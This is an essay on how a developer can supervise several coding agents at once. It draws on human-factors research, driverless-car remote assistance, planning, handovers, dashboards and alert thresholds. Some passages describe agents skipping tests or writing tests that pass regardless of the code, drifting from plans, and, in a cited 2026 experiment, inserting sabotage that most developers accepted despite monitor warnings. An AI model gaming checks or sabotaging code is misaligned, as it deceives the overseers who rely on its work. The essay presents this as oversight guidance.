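A simple model captures this trade-off. She checks an agent every T hours, and each check costs her k minutes, so checking costs k/T minutes per hour. The agent makes r serious errors per hour, and each one costs c minutes of rework for every hour that it goes undetected. An error can begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts for half the interval, T/2. The total cost per hour is

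k/T + rcT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −k/T² + rc/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2k/(rc))

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes, the agent makes one serious error every ten hours (r = 0.1), and each hour an error goes undetected adds 60 minutes of rework (c = 60). Then the best interval T is √(6/6), or one hour. Checking takes 3 minutes per hour, and rework takes another 3 on average. If undetected errors add rework ten times as fast (c = 600), the best interval is √(6/60) hours, or about 19 minutes. Because of the square root, a tenfold increase in rework calls for checking only about three times as often.

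Agent A, which is changing how the shop charges customers, might belong in the higher-stakes category, and the other two agents in the lower-stakes one. The developer would then check A about every 19 minutes and B and C once an hour. These checks would take about 15 or 16 minutes of each hour, not counting time spent making corrections or answering questions.

She has to guess r and c, but the guesses can be rough, because checking twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total time lost by only 25%. In the first example, half-hour and two-hour intervals both lose 7.5 minutes per hour, compared with 6 at the best interval. The model also gives an estimate of how often she should have looked, which Moray and Inagaki wanted before anyone called a supervisor complacent.

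The numbers are invented, and the model has several assumptions that may not hold for real agents:

- **Errors arise at a steady rate.** An agent may in fact make more of them on an unfamiliar task or late in a long session.
- **Every check finds every error.** If a check catches only half of them, an error lasts for an average of one and a half intervals, and the best interval in the first example falls from an hour to about 35 minutes. Even this is too hopeful if the supervisor overlooks the same error in the same way each time.
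- **A check costs the same however long she waits.** After two hours there is more to read than after one. If reading grows in proportion to the time since the last check, it adds the same cost per hour at any interval and does not affect the choice. In that case k should include only the fixed cost of turning to the agent, finding her place and getting back to her own work.
- **Damage grows steadily until she finds the error.** A faulty change in a separate copy of the code may cost almost nothing until somebody merges it, and a great deal afterwards. It is then better to check just before the merge than at fixed times.

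The last assumption fails completely for irreversible actions. If an agent deletes the table of orders and there is no backup, the shop loses all its order records at once. Checking every minute instead of every hour would only let the developer find out sooner. The same is true of a payment that the shop can't recall or an email to every customer. The developer needs to block such actions beforehand, either by withholding the access they require or by making the agent wait for her approval. Each of these controls adds to her interaction time, so she should reserve them for actions she can't undo.

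### How driverless-car companies staff remote assistance

At some driverless-car companies, a few people already support many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, although some of those cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet was then providing over 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 rides per assistant per hour. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* gives a more recent fleet size of over 3,800 but repeats the February staffing figure, so the current ratio is unclear.

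One assistant can support far more cars than one developer can support coding agents because assistants only answer requests for advice and do not monitor the cars. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it could pass in more than one way, and it can reject the advice. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey that these interactions typically last seconds and that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. As an illustration, if each request took 30 seconds, one assistant could serve 43 cars as long as each car asked about once every 21 minutes.

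Nobody outside the companies can compare this with the real rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) examines seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo also declined to give its official ratio of assistants to vehicles.

Waymo's assistants work as a pool, and the company assigns each request to an available person with the right certification. Two people can therefore respond when two cars send requests at once, while the developer's agents all have to wait for her. A team of developers could share the requests, but this would work less well than it does for cars because the decisions can require more background knowledge. A trained stranger can often judge from the cameras whether a lane is blocked, but someone who knows the shop should decide whether it refunds past customers automatically.

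The companies also plan for slow or missing answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes a rule that an unanswered request must not affect the safety of Aurora's driverless trucks. A truck could, for example, pull off the freeway. In the same collection of letters to Markey, Zoox says it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Similarly, a developer can start fewer agents on a day full of meetings.

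Remote assistants are also not supposed to do other work while they wait. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, and May Mobility blocks general web browsing on its assistants' computers. The ratio of one person to 43 cars is therefore a poor guide to how many agents someone can supervise while also writing a design document.

A high ratio of agents to supervisors also does not show that the supervisors give good answers. According to the senator's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report does not establish whether workload contributed to the mistake. The car was designed to reject unsafe advice, but that safeguard also failed.

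### Agents that manage other agents

A developer can also run more agents than her own fan-out allows by having one agent direct several others. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sorts sessions into nine categories, one of which is orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. Since that category includes ordinary pipelines, its size would not show how many people supervise agents through another agent.

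Counting sessions is misleading under this arrangement, because a developer with one window open may be responsible for six agents, the manager and five others. If the manager handles most of the agents' questions, she has fewer to answer, so the formula gives a higher number of agents. But a misunderstanding by the manager can spread to all five. If this makes an undetected error five times as harmful, with c = 300 instead of 60, the best checking interval falls from an hour to about 27 minutes. She also sees the five agents' work mainly through the manager's summaries, so each check is less likely to find what went wrong.

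### Signs that the number is too high

The formulas give a starting point, but their inputs are guesses, and a supervisor learns more from what happens once the agents are running.

The easiest sign to measure is how long agents' questions go unanswered. Most tools record when an agent stopped and when the next message arrived, so the developer can look up the gap. If agents often wait longer than it takes her to write an answer, she has either too many agents or too much other work. Gaps she planned, such as leaving an agent idle until after lunch, don't count.

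Constant questions from agents can also be a sign that a supervisor is running too many. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues described running five or six sessions and being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". His agents may not have waited long, but checking on them took up nearly all his time. Someone who also had a document to finish would have reached her limit well before that point.

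Forgotten instructions are harder to measure. Before opening an agent's window, the developer can test herself by recalling what she asked it to do and which files it must leave alone. If she has to scroll back, she is taking longer to reorient than she allowed for. Forgetting may also lead her to give two agents the same task or contradictory instructions. In the drone experiment, people sometimes forgot to arm and fire at a target, so a drone circled for no reason.

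Unread results are the most serious sign, because they can make the number of agents look right. Suppose the developer stops opening changed files and accepts each agent's summary instead. Her visits shrink from three minutes to one, and the formula now gives a fan-out of 12/1 + 1 = 13. Her agents no longer wait, and she finishes more tasks per day. But interaction time is the time needed to bring an agent's work up to an acceptable standard, and after a one-minute visit she does not know whether the work meets it. When finished sessions pile up unread, or she merges changes she could not describe to a colleague, she should let some agents finish and not start new ones until she has caught up.

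## Agreeing on plans, limits and roles before agents start

Everything that went wrong during the developer's morning came from something left unsettled before her agents started. She had not told agent A what to do about customers who had already paid twice, or told agent B not to skip tests. Nobody had decided whether the fields in the order records would keep their names while agents A and C worked. She could have settled all of this in a few minutes, when she was thinking about the agents anyway.

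### Writing the plan

A plan for one agent can fit on half a page. It gives the goal, the non-goals (nearby work that the agent should leave alone) and a test of success. It also lists what the agent may change by itself and what it has to ask about. For the online shop, the three plans might look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Stop the double charges | Add gift cards to the checkout page | Write tests for the order history |
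| Non-goals | Refunds for past customers | Changes to card payments | Repairs to bugs it finds |
| Test of success | Clicking "pay" twice produces one charge | A gift card pays for an order, and all tests pass with none skipped or deleted | The tests fail when the developer breaks the order history on purpose |
| May change | Billing files | Checkout files | Test files for the order history |
| Must ask about | Any change to the order records | Adding outside software | Anything outside those files |

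The success criterion needs the most thought, because an agent can meet a careless one without doing the job. If the criterion were "all tests pass", agent B could skip the failing test. Agent C could write tests that pass whatever the code does, so the developer deliberately breaks something to see whether the tests fail.

Listing non-goals settles some questions in advance. If refunds are on the list, agent A has no reason to stop after twenty minutes and wait until 11:40 for an answer. The last row can then be short, with only the decisions the developer wants to make herself.

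Next she looks for tasks that could conflict. Two agents can work in different files and still depend on the same field name, so besides comparing lists of files, she lists what the tasks share, such as field names, data formats and test accounts, and keeps those fixed for the morning. Giving each agent its own copy of the project only postpones the conflict until she combines the copies. If agent A can't repair the bug without renaming a field, agent C should start after A has finished.

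Finally, she writes down the name of one person who is responsible for each session, and a stand-in for when that person is busy. The stand-in has to know they have this role and have the access to stop the agent.

### What developers say planning does for them

Park and colleagues looked for habits like these in 12,912 comments from 102 Reddit threads, dated May to August 2026. Many developers there used planning to free up time away from the agent, and said that a good plan let them stop monitoring and wait. One described agents that ran "for days without interruption", which left time to manage other agents. Another said that with tight enough plans for the architecture and the tests, a whole job could run in one pass without corrections.

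One developer wrote a "change contract" before prompting the agent, with "allowed files, expected behavior, and what it must not touch". Another recommended a one-line definition of done, such as "this test passes and nothing outside file X changes", so that anything else the agent might do was out of bounds. Some developers had the agent interview them until it ran out of questions, or had a model from another company criticise the plan.

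One developer wrote the outline of the program and let the agent fill it in, partly to make sure they knew the design. This may also help with the out-of-the-loop problem, since someone who has worked out the structure has done part of the thinking.

The same threads contain many complaints about agents that departed from the plan by making up new criteria or adding work nobody had asked for. In long sessions with many corrections, agents began to build on their own earlier assumptions. Developers responded by cutting the work into smaller pieces and using tools that repeated the goal with every prompt. They also turned some rules into hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. A hook would suit the ban on skipping tests because hooks run every time, whereas an agent can read a written rule and later give it little weight, as one developer explained.

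Nobody checked the work of the agents that ran for days. Enthusiasts are probably overrepresented, since 96 of the 102 threads came from two forums devoted to particular coding agents. Developers may also write their best plans for the tasks they understand best, which would have needed fewer corrections anyway. Park and colleagues say the effect of planning on later correction still needs to be tested. Until then, a developer can compare the time she spends planning with the time it saves her, since ten minutes of planning is worthwhile if it spares her three visits of four minutes each.

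### Shared mental models and closed loops

Research on human teams gives a reason to expect plans to help. Members of a good team can often anticipate one another because they have a shared mental model, meaning that they understand the task, the plan and each member's role in similar enough ways. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, a broader term that includes shared mental models. They found a strong positive relationship between team cognition and how well teams worked together.

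Team members can all know the same things, or they can know different things and be aware of who knows what. In the 2010 data, knowing who knows what had the stronger link to performance. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with newer studies and found that shared knowledge had the stronger link. A supervisor and her stand-in probably need some of each. Both should know that agent A must not issue refunds, but only one of them needs to know whom to ask in the finance department.

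These findings are correlations among people. Teams may come to agree because they are doing well, and an agent may not have anything that resembles a human mental model. The National Academies add that shared mental models are hard to measure objectively even in people, and they expect many mismatches between people and AI systems, which get their information from different sources. For example, Agent A can read all of the shop's code but was not in last week's meeting about refunds.

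In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue that participants in joint work have to agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. The agreement, which they call the Basic Compact, is often unspoken. It obliges anyone who drops out of the work to tell the others, so an agent that stalls without sending an alert has broken it.

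People who work together for a long time learn to predict each other. Klein and colleagues point out that organisations with high staff turnover can't rely on this, so they use explicit procedures instead. A supervisor of agents is in much the same position, because a new session starts with little beyond the files and instructions she gives it. A more adaptable agent can also be harder to predict, which is a reason to give capable agents firm limits too.

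Writing a plan down does not establish common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a display the whole staff shared. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his officers had noticed it, so he called the officer to make sure. Radio operators deal with the same uncertainty by saying "roger that" to confirm that they have received a message.

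In closed-loop communication, the receiver says what he has understood, and the sender confirms or corrects it. The developer can do this by asking an agent, before it starts, to state what it will change, what it will leave alone and when it will stop. An agent can easily repeat a plan word for word, so asking about a specific case reveals more. She might ask agent A what it will do if it finds a customer who has already paid twice. A correct answer shows that the plan was clear on this point at the start, though the agent may still drift from it later.

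Whenever the plan changes, everyone who relies on it has to confirm the new version. If the developer tells agent A in its window that it may rename the field after all, but doesn't update the written plan, her stand-in will be working from outdated rules.

### Who is flying and who is monitoring

Airlines keep roles clear in a two-pilot cockpit by making one the pilot flying and the other the pilot monitoring. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the flight path, and speaks up when something is wrong. Both roles continue while the autopilot is on, because it still has to be managed and the flight still has to be watched.

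Pilots also hand over control aloud. American flight instructors teach a three-part exchange. The pilot giving up control says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". This prevents the dangerous situations in which both pilots are steering or neither is.

Captains whose crews made fewer errors voiced more of their plans and asked for more information, according to a passage that Johnson quotes for students in *Human Error and Group Work*. But defined roles don't guarantee that a crew will catch a mistake. In August 2005, both pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 overlooked a wrongly set pressurisation switch and lost consciousness as the cabin air thinned. The autopilot kept to the programmed route until the fuel ran out over Greece. The Flight Safety Foundation cites the accident to show how much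 depends on checklists and monitoring.

The developer has no second pilot, so she assigns the agents' tasks, monitors them and judges the results herself, while also writing her document. These roles can conflict. She wants gift cards on the site by noon, which gives her a reason to believe agent B's report that it has finished, but as its overseer she ought to doubt it. Writing the test of success beforehand helps, because she sets the standard before she is tempted to lower it. For the payment code, she could ask a colleague to make the final decision.

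### When two people share the watching

Adding a second supervisor often reduces missed problems by less than expected, and experiments with older kinds of automation show why. If each supervisor overlooks three problems in ten and they work independently, both should overlook the same problem only about 9% of the time.

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had missed. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment. The 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch and also did multiplication problems. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six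 events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and people working alone on either measure.

Ordering people to verify every instruction didn't help significantly. Explaining beforehand how automation misleads its users reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many events as before. Even so, the training helped more than Parasuraman and Manzey's review would suggest.

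Skitka did not record how often people checked the aid, so the pairs may have failed for various reasons. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) did record this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They gave 36 people three jobs in a simulated chemical plant, including checking an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Some people believed they were the only one checking, while others believed a partner was checking the same decisions.

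People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 decisions on average, while those with a partner checked about 85. This is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 different decisions on average, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest real gain. But two people working independently at the solo rate would together have checked about 137.

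The remedy may take little effort. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek again found that people who shared the checking did less of it and caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. Two supervisors who share a set of agents should therefore record who checked what and review the record together afterwards.

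Sharing work with a machine can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. In one of the two conditions, a robot arm supposedly inspected the boards first and marked what it found. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone.

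The two groups searched for the same length of time, covered about the same area and rated their effort equally high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the robot's partners looked without paying full attention, but did not measure attention. Another possible explanation is that the partners had less practice at spotting unmarked defects and less reason to expect any, because the robot had left them nothing to find for three blocks. Either way, the time they spent searching was a poor guide to how much they would find.

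Second checks can work, however. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), Cymek had people search images for rare targets one after the other, with no other task. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first person's marks, but they spent less time searching when they could. In both cases, pairs found more targets than individuals. It therefore seems better for two supervisors to take turns than to watch the same agents together while each does other work. A supervisor giving a finished change a second check should look at it before reading the first person's verdict.

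### Is the agent a teammate?

If people loaf with a robot as they do with a colleague, it is tempting to call it a teammate. The National Academies expect AI systems to act increasingly as teammates by anticipating people's needs, backing them up and reporting on progress. Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA connect this idea with crew resource management, which airlines introduced after accidents in which the crew was at fault, and which trains crews to use everyone's knowledge and abilities.

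Comparing agents to teammates explains some things that comparing them to tools does not. A person using a hammer notices when it breaks, but an agent can fail while its supervisor is busy elsewhere, so it has to report its own trouble. Two agents can also both do good work and still produce a broken result, as A and C did. Making each of them more skilled would not necessarily have helped, because the fault lay in their coordination. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, concluded from the comparison with teams that people must be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

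Klein and colleagues wanted automation to be a better team player but doubted that it could be a full member of a team. They wrote that no automation that existed or was in prospect at the time could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make with each other. At best, a future agent might resemble a young child or a novice who takes everything literally. This is partly outdated, since today's agents can ask what an instruction means and suggest a different goal. But an agent that agrees to leave refunds alone may forget the agreement late in a long session, and it has no job or reputation to lose if it does.

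The more worrying objection is that the word "teammate" encourages people to trust agents for the wrong reasons. People often predict a colleague's behavior by imagining what they would do in the colleague's place, and Klein and colleagues warn that this usually fails with machines. A developer who would never hide a failing test may assume that agent B wouldn't either. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports that when robots are presented as teammates, people can treat them as members of their own group. The study measured emotional reactions, though, and did not show that people checked the robots' work less carefully.

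Separating coordination from responsibility resolves much of the disagreement. The team research is useful for deciding what an agent should report and how a supervisor should confirm a plan, even if she doesn't believe the agent is committed to the goal. But it is not a reason to make the agent responsible for the result. One person should be responsible at any given moment, including while the supervisor is away.

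### A written handover

Suppose the developer, Ruth, has a call from 10:30 to 11:15 and can't look at her agents during it. Her colleague Colin has agreed to stand in. At 10:20 she sends him this note:

> Colin, please take agents A, B and C from 10:30. I'm in a call until 11:15 and won't see messages. The plans in the project folder are up to date.
>
> Agent A has found the cause of the double charge and is writing the fix. Finance is still deciding about refunds for past customers. If A asks, tell it to leave past orders alone.
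>
> Agent B is working on gift cards, and the test for expired cards has failed twice. Please make sure it fixes the code rather than skipping the test. I last read its changes at 10:05 and have checked nothing since.
>
> Agent C has had no problems so far with the order history tests. If it asks to edit anything outside its test files, say no.
>
> You can answer any question that the plans cover. If an agent is about to touch live customer data, or you aren't sure, stop it and leave the decision to me.

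Ruth's note is short because the plans already contain the goals and limits. She adds what Colin could not learn from them, such as the pending decision in finance and the test she is worried about. She also says where her checking stopped. Without that sentence, he might assume she had approved everything agent B did before 10:30. The last paragraph gives him a safe choice if he gets stuck, since all three agents can wait.

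Colin replies that he will take over agents A, B and C at 10:30, that A should leave past orders alone, and that he will look for a skipped test. Ruth confirms. If he had written that A could go ahead with the refunds, she would have had ten minutes to correct him. If he had sent only a thumbs-up, she would have known only that he had seen the message. The agents are still hers until he accepts, and if he hasn't answered by 10:30, she pauses them before joining the call.

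Handing the agents back needs the same care. If Ruth's call runs past 11:15, Colin may assume that she is watching the agents again while she assumes that he still is. To avoid this, they agree that he stays responsible for the agents until she writes that she has taken them back. He then tells her what he decided and what he did not check.

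## Following running agents while working on something else

On a morning without calls, Ruth has no colleague standing in, so she has to follow agents A, B and C herself while she writes her design document. She can't read everything they produce, so she depends on a display she can read at a glance and on alerts that interrupt her writing. A poor display can leave her confident in a mistaken view of what the agents are doing. If the alerts are poorly set, either they interrupt her all morning or she learns to ignore them.

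### What a status display has to show

Most tools show whether a session is still running, which covers only part of the first of Endsley's three levels of awareness. A more useful display would include information for each level. The last column shows what it could have shown Ruth on the morning things went wrong.

| Level | What the display shows | On the bad morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Whether each agent is running, blocked, waiting for an answer or finished, and for how long | Agent A has been waiting for an answer for 20 minutes |
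| Comprehension | Progress measured against the plan's test of success, and any change outside the agent's limits | Agent B: 41 tests passed, 1 skipped, and the plan allows none |
| Projection | The agent's next step, what it shares with other agents, and when it will need a person | Agent A is about to rename a field that agent C's tests use |

The number of skipped tests should come directly from the test runner, because agent B's summary left it out. "Finished" also has to be a separate status from "checked", or completed tasks will look correct before anyone has checked them.

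Projection is the hardest level to support. The agent has to report what it will do next, and other software has to compare that with the other agents' plans. Forecasts in minutes are unreliable because agents' running times vary so widely. Instead of a time, it is safer to show the event that will require Ruth, such as "needs a decision once the cause is found".

The display should also show when it last received data. If the software behind it crashes, three agents that were running at 9:10 will still appear to be running at 10:00.

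### How developers keep track without one

Long and colleagues interviewed their 14 developers in June 2026. All worked in one research organisation at Microsoft, half as doctoral interns, and all had run parallel sessions at least ten times. They estimated that parallel sessions made up 45% of their coding time, almost as much as single sessions. Most ran two to four sessions at once. The most that each had ever run ranged from three to eight, though one developer also described handing small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. They usually started another session because they didn't want to wait for the first.

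Ten of the 14 developers arranged their windows to see every session at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. With either arrangement, developers often missed updates when they turned away even briefly. One developer, who compared working across three sessions to playing quarterback, sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in one of them. Developers missed questions and errors most consistently, even though these needed an immediate response.

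Long and colleagues grouped what the developers did about this into five practices:

- **Planning** which tasks to run in parallel and what each agent needs to know.
- **Isolating** the sessions so that agents do not interfere with one another. Eleven of the 14 split up the code or the tasks for this purpose.
- **Logging** instructions, decisions and progress. Seven kept text files, and one who got absorbed in a single window could not remember what the agent in another had been told to do.
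- **Observing** all the agents from one place, which is what the window arrangements were for.
- **Triaging**, or working out which session needs attention now. Developers watched for a spinner to stop, or got suspicious when a three-minute deployment was still running after ten.

### An experiment with a shared dashboard

Their tool, ParallelPilot, supports all five practices. It has a planning page that looks for conflicts between tasks, a log of each session, and a dashboard with one card per task, arranged in columns for finished, running and upcoming work. Each running task's card lists the files the agent has touched and a one-line summary of its activity. A language model reads the logs, and a card turns yellow and blinks when its agent hits an error, asks a question or has been inactive for a long time.

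Sixteen developers from the same company tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Fifteen of them rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and GitHub Copilot with whatever method they liked for the other. Half used ParallelPilot first. They had 20 minutes per project to complete six tickets (short written descriptions of changes to make). In each project, two tickets required changes to the same file and two others depended on each other, so careless planning would cause problems.

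| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets finished, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
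| Knew what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. The true difference may be larger, because anyone who finished all six tickets early could not score any higher. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it.

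The last two rows matter more for oversight. The developers felt much better informed about when agents needed them, but barely better able to steer them. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in control, but the interviews suggest why there may have been none. Checking on sessions by hand is tedious, but some developers said it had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing, and they did less of it with the dashboard. One called this "giving up my internal representation", and another noticed a tendency to keep moving forward and ask the agents fewer questions. This looks like a mild case of the out-of-the-loop problem.

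The dashboard also detects agents that have stopped. An agent building the wrong thing is still running, so its card looks like any other running agent's. The developer has to look at the work itself to notice the mistake.

The awareness scores are the developers' own ratings. Nobody paused the session to ask them what agent B was doing, so the experiment shows only that they felt more aware. The developers also did not have to review or merge any code. Long and colleagues checked that the finished tickets corresponded to real changes, but did not measure whether developers caught more mistakes. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the dashboard from that of the planning page. In an exploratory analysis, developers who reported larger gains in planning and coordination also showed larger gains in speed, while gains in monitoring were not clearly linked to speed.

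For someone in Ruth's position, the biggest limitation is that the agents were these developers' only work for 20 minutes, with the dashboard on one of three screens. The study did not test whether a blinking card would have caught their eye while they were writing a difficult paragraph.

### How much of an agent's reasoning to show

A display could give Ruth more to judge by if it also showed why an agent was doing something. The US Army's convoy experiments with an agent called RoboLeader, described earlier, tested how much explanation helps people who have other duties. Wright and colleagues analysed results from 60 people in each of the two experiments, all recruited through a university. Each person completed three missions of about half an hour while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions. RoboLeader suggested six route changes per mission, two of which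 were wrong. The map and the commander's messages contained everything people needed to spot the wrong ones.

In the first experiment, one group of 20 saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third group saw the reason and how many hours old the report was.

People who got no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions, compared with 1.14 for those who got the reason. Adding the age of the report raised the average to 2.65, even though it was only one more number to read.

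Wright and colleagues suggest that the third group had too much information, and that the age of a report was ambiguous. Ambiguity seems the better explanation, because overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and a person who reads that a report is four hours old still has to decide whether it is wrong. Many seem to have left that decision to the agent.

The group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions from RoboLeader also gave it the lowest usability ratings, possibly because they were looking at its suggestions more critically. If so, supervisors may rate a tool that makes them more careful lower than one that lets them relax. This is another reason to be cautious about self-reported ratings such as those for ParallelPilot.

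In the second experiment, people saw hazards on both the current route and the proposed one, and the explanations listed each hazard and how much weight RoboLeader had given it. The three groups accepted 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong suggestions on average, and the differences were not significant. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, but they also rejected between three and four of the 12 correct ones, compared with about one before. Overall, they made about 13 correct choices out of 18, compared with nearly 15 in the first experiment. The extra information seems to have made them more willing to overrule the agent without making them better at judging when to do so. This comparison is rough, because weighing two routes is a harder task and different people took part.

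Reading the explanations had little downside for these people because the simulation paused while they decided, but Ruth's deadline gets closer as she reads. A single line giving the reason for an agent's next step is probably a good default for her, with the evidence one click away. Details she would have to interpret should come with their consequence. For example, "Read the plan at 9:00" is as ambiguous as the age of the convoy's reports, whereas "working from an old plan, changed at 9:20" makes the problem clear.

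### When to interrupt

Even a good display does nothing for someone who is looking at another window. McFarlane, in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human–Computer Interaction* (2002), counts the supervision of autonomous services in the background among the activities that make interruptions unavoidable. The designer can still choose how they arrive:

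- An **immediate** interruption demands a response at once, such as a window that covers Ruth's document until she deals with it.
- A **negotiated** interruption announces itself and lets her choose when to respond, as a yellow card does.
- A **scheduled** interruption comes at a set time, such as every half hour.
- A **mediated** interruption waits until software judges that the moment is right, for instance at a natural break between two pieces of work.

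McFarlane had compared all four in an experiment with 36 people, which he reported in his dissertation, *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1998). They played a computer game while a matching task kept interrupting them. No method was best on every measure. People generally did best when they could negotiate the interruptions, but they risked leaving the matching task too long. When they had to respond immediately, they did the matching task promptly but were less efficient overall.

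Interruptions are less disruptive at natural breaks, according to *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006). When people were interrupted in the middle of a task rather than between tasks, their main tasks took 3% to 27% longer and they made twice as many errors. Software can apparently find some of these better moments by itself. In initial results from *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction*, people resumed their main task significantly faster when a system took their situation into account.

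*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested notification schedules outside the laboratory, with 237 people over two weeks. Those who got their phone notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and productive than those who got them as usual. People who received none at all gained little and were more anxious about missing something. Again, these are feelings rather than measured output, and phone notifications rarely concern problems as serious as software that might be charging customers twice.

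None of these experiments involved AI agents, but together they suggest sorting events by how much harm a delay would do. An agent that has stopped to ask a question can usually wait ten minutes, so a negotiated alert is enough. A completed task can wait for the next planned check. Immediate interruptions make sense when damage may grow while the supervisor finishes what they are doing.

Even then, Ruth can take a few seconds to type three or four words of her next sentence before she opens the agent's window. Experiments have found that people resume a task sooner if they get a short warning before the interruption, which gives them time to note what they were about to do.

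### False alarms and missed alarms

An alert can fail by going off when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. After enough false alarms, a supervisor will respond to alerts slowly or not at all. After the alerts miss a few problems, she will stop believing that silence means all is well and start checking the agents every few minutes, which is the work the alerts were supposed to spare her.

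Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared the effects of false alarms and misses in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In their study, 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than one prone to misses. Misses seemed to affect only how much people relied on the aid when it was silent. False alarms affected both this and how people responded to alerts, perhaps because an aid that is so visibly wrong loses credibility altogether.

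False alarms are hard to avoid when real problems are rare. Suppose Ruth's agents make 200 changes in a morning, four of which depart from the plan, and a program flags suspicious changes. On a sensitive setting, it catches all four but also flags 5% of the good changes, or about ten, so only four of its 14 alerts are real. On a strict setting, it might raise only one false alarm but miss two of the four problems.

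As agents improve, a larger share of the alerts are false. If only one change in 200 departs from the plan, the sensitive setting still produces about ten false alarms, so only one alert in 11 is real. Ruth could reasonably conclude that the alerts are useless, and because the agents rarely depart from the plan, she also has less reason to check their work without an alert.

A threshold should therefore depend on what an interruption costs and what it saves. It is worth interrupting Ruth if

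probability of a real problem × time saved by responding now > time lost to the interruption

Responding now saves Ruth the extra rework that would build up before her next planned check. In the invented figures from the model of checking intervals, an error by agent A adds ten minutes of rework for every minute it continues, so responding ten minutes before the next check saves 100 minutes. If an interruption takes five minutes of Ruth's time, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a problem is above 5%. An error by agent B adds only one minute of rework per minute. With half an hour until the next check, responding saves 30 minutes, so the probability must be above 5/30, or about 17%.

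These thresholds are too low for a sound or a pop-up. At 5%, 19 out of 20 borderline alerts would be false, and the formula leaves out how each false alert worsens Ruth's response to the next one. A sound or pop-up can be reserved for strong evidence of a serious problem, while weak evidence only marks the agent's card for her next check. She then sees the doubtful cases without learning to ignore the interruptions.

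An alert can fail even when it is rare and accurate. Long and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with over 100 developers whose coding agent inserted sabotage into their work. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the warnings. An alert that names the file and the broken rule at least gives the supervisor something specific to check.

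### One hour with three agents

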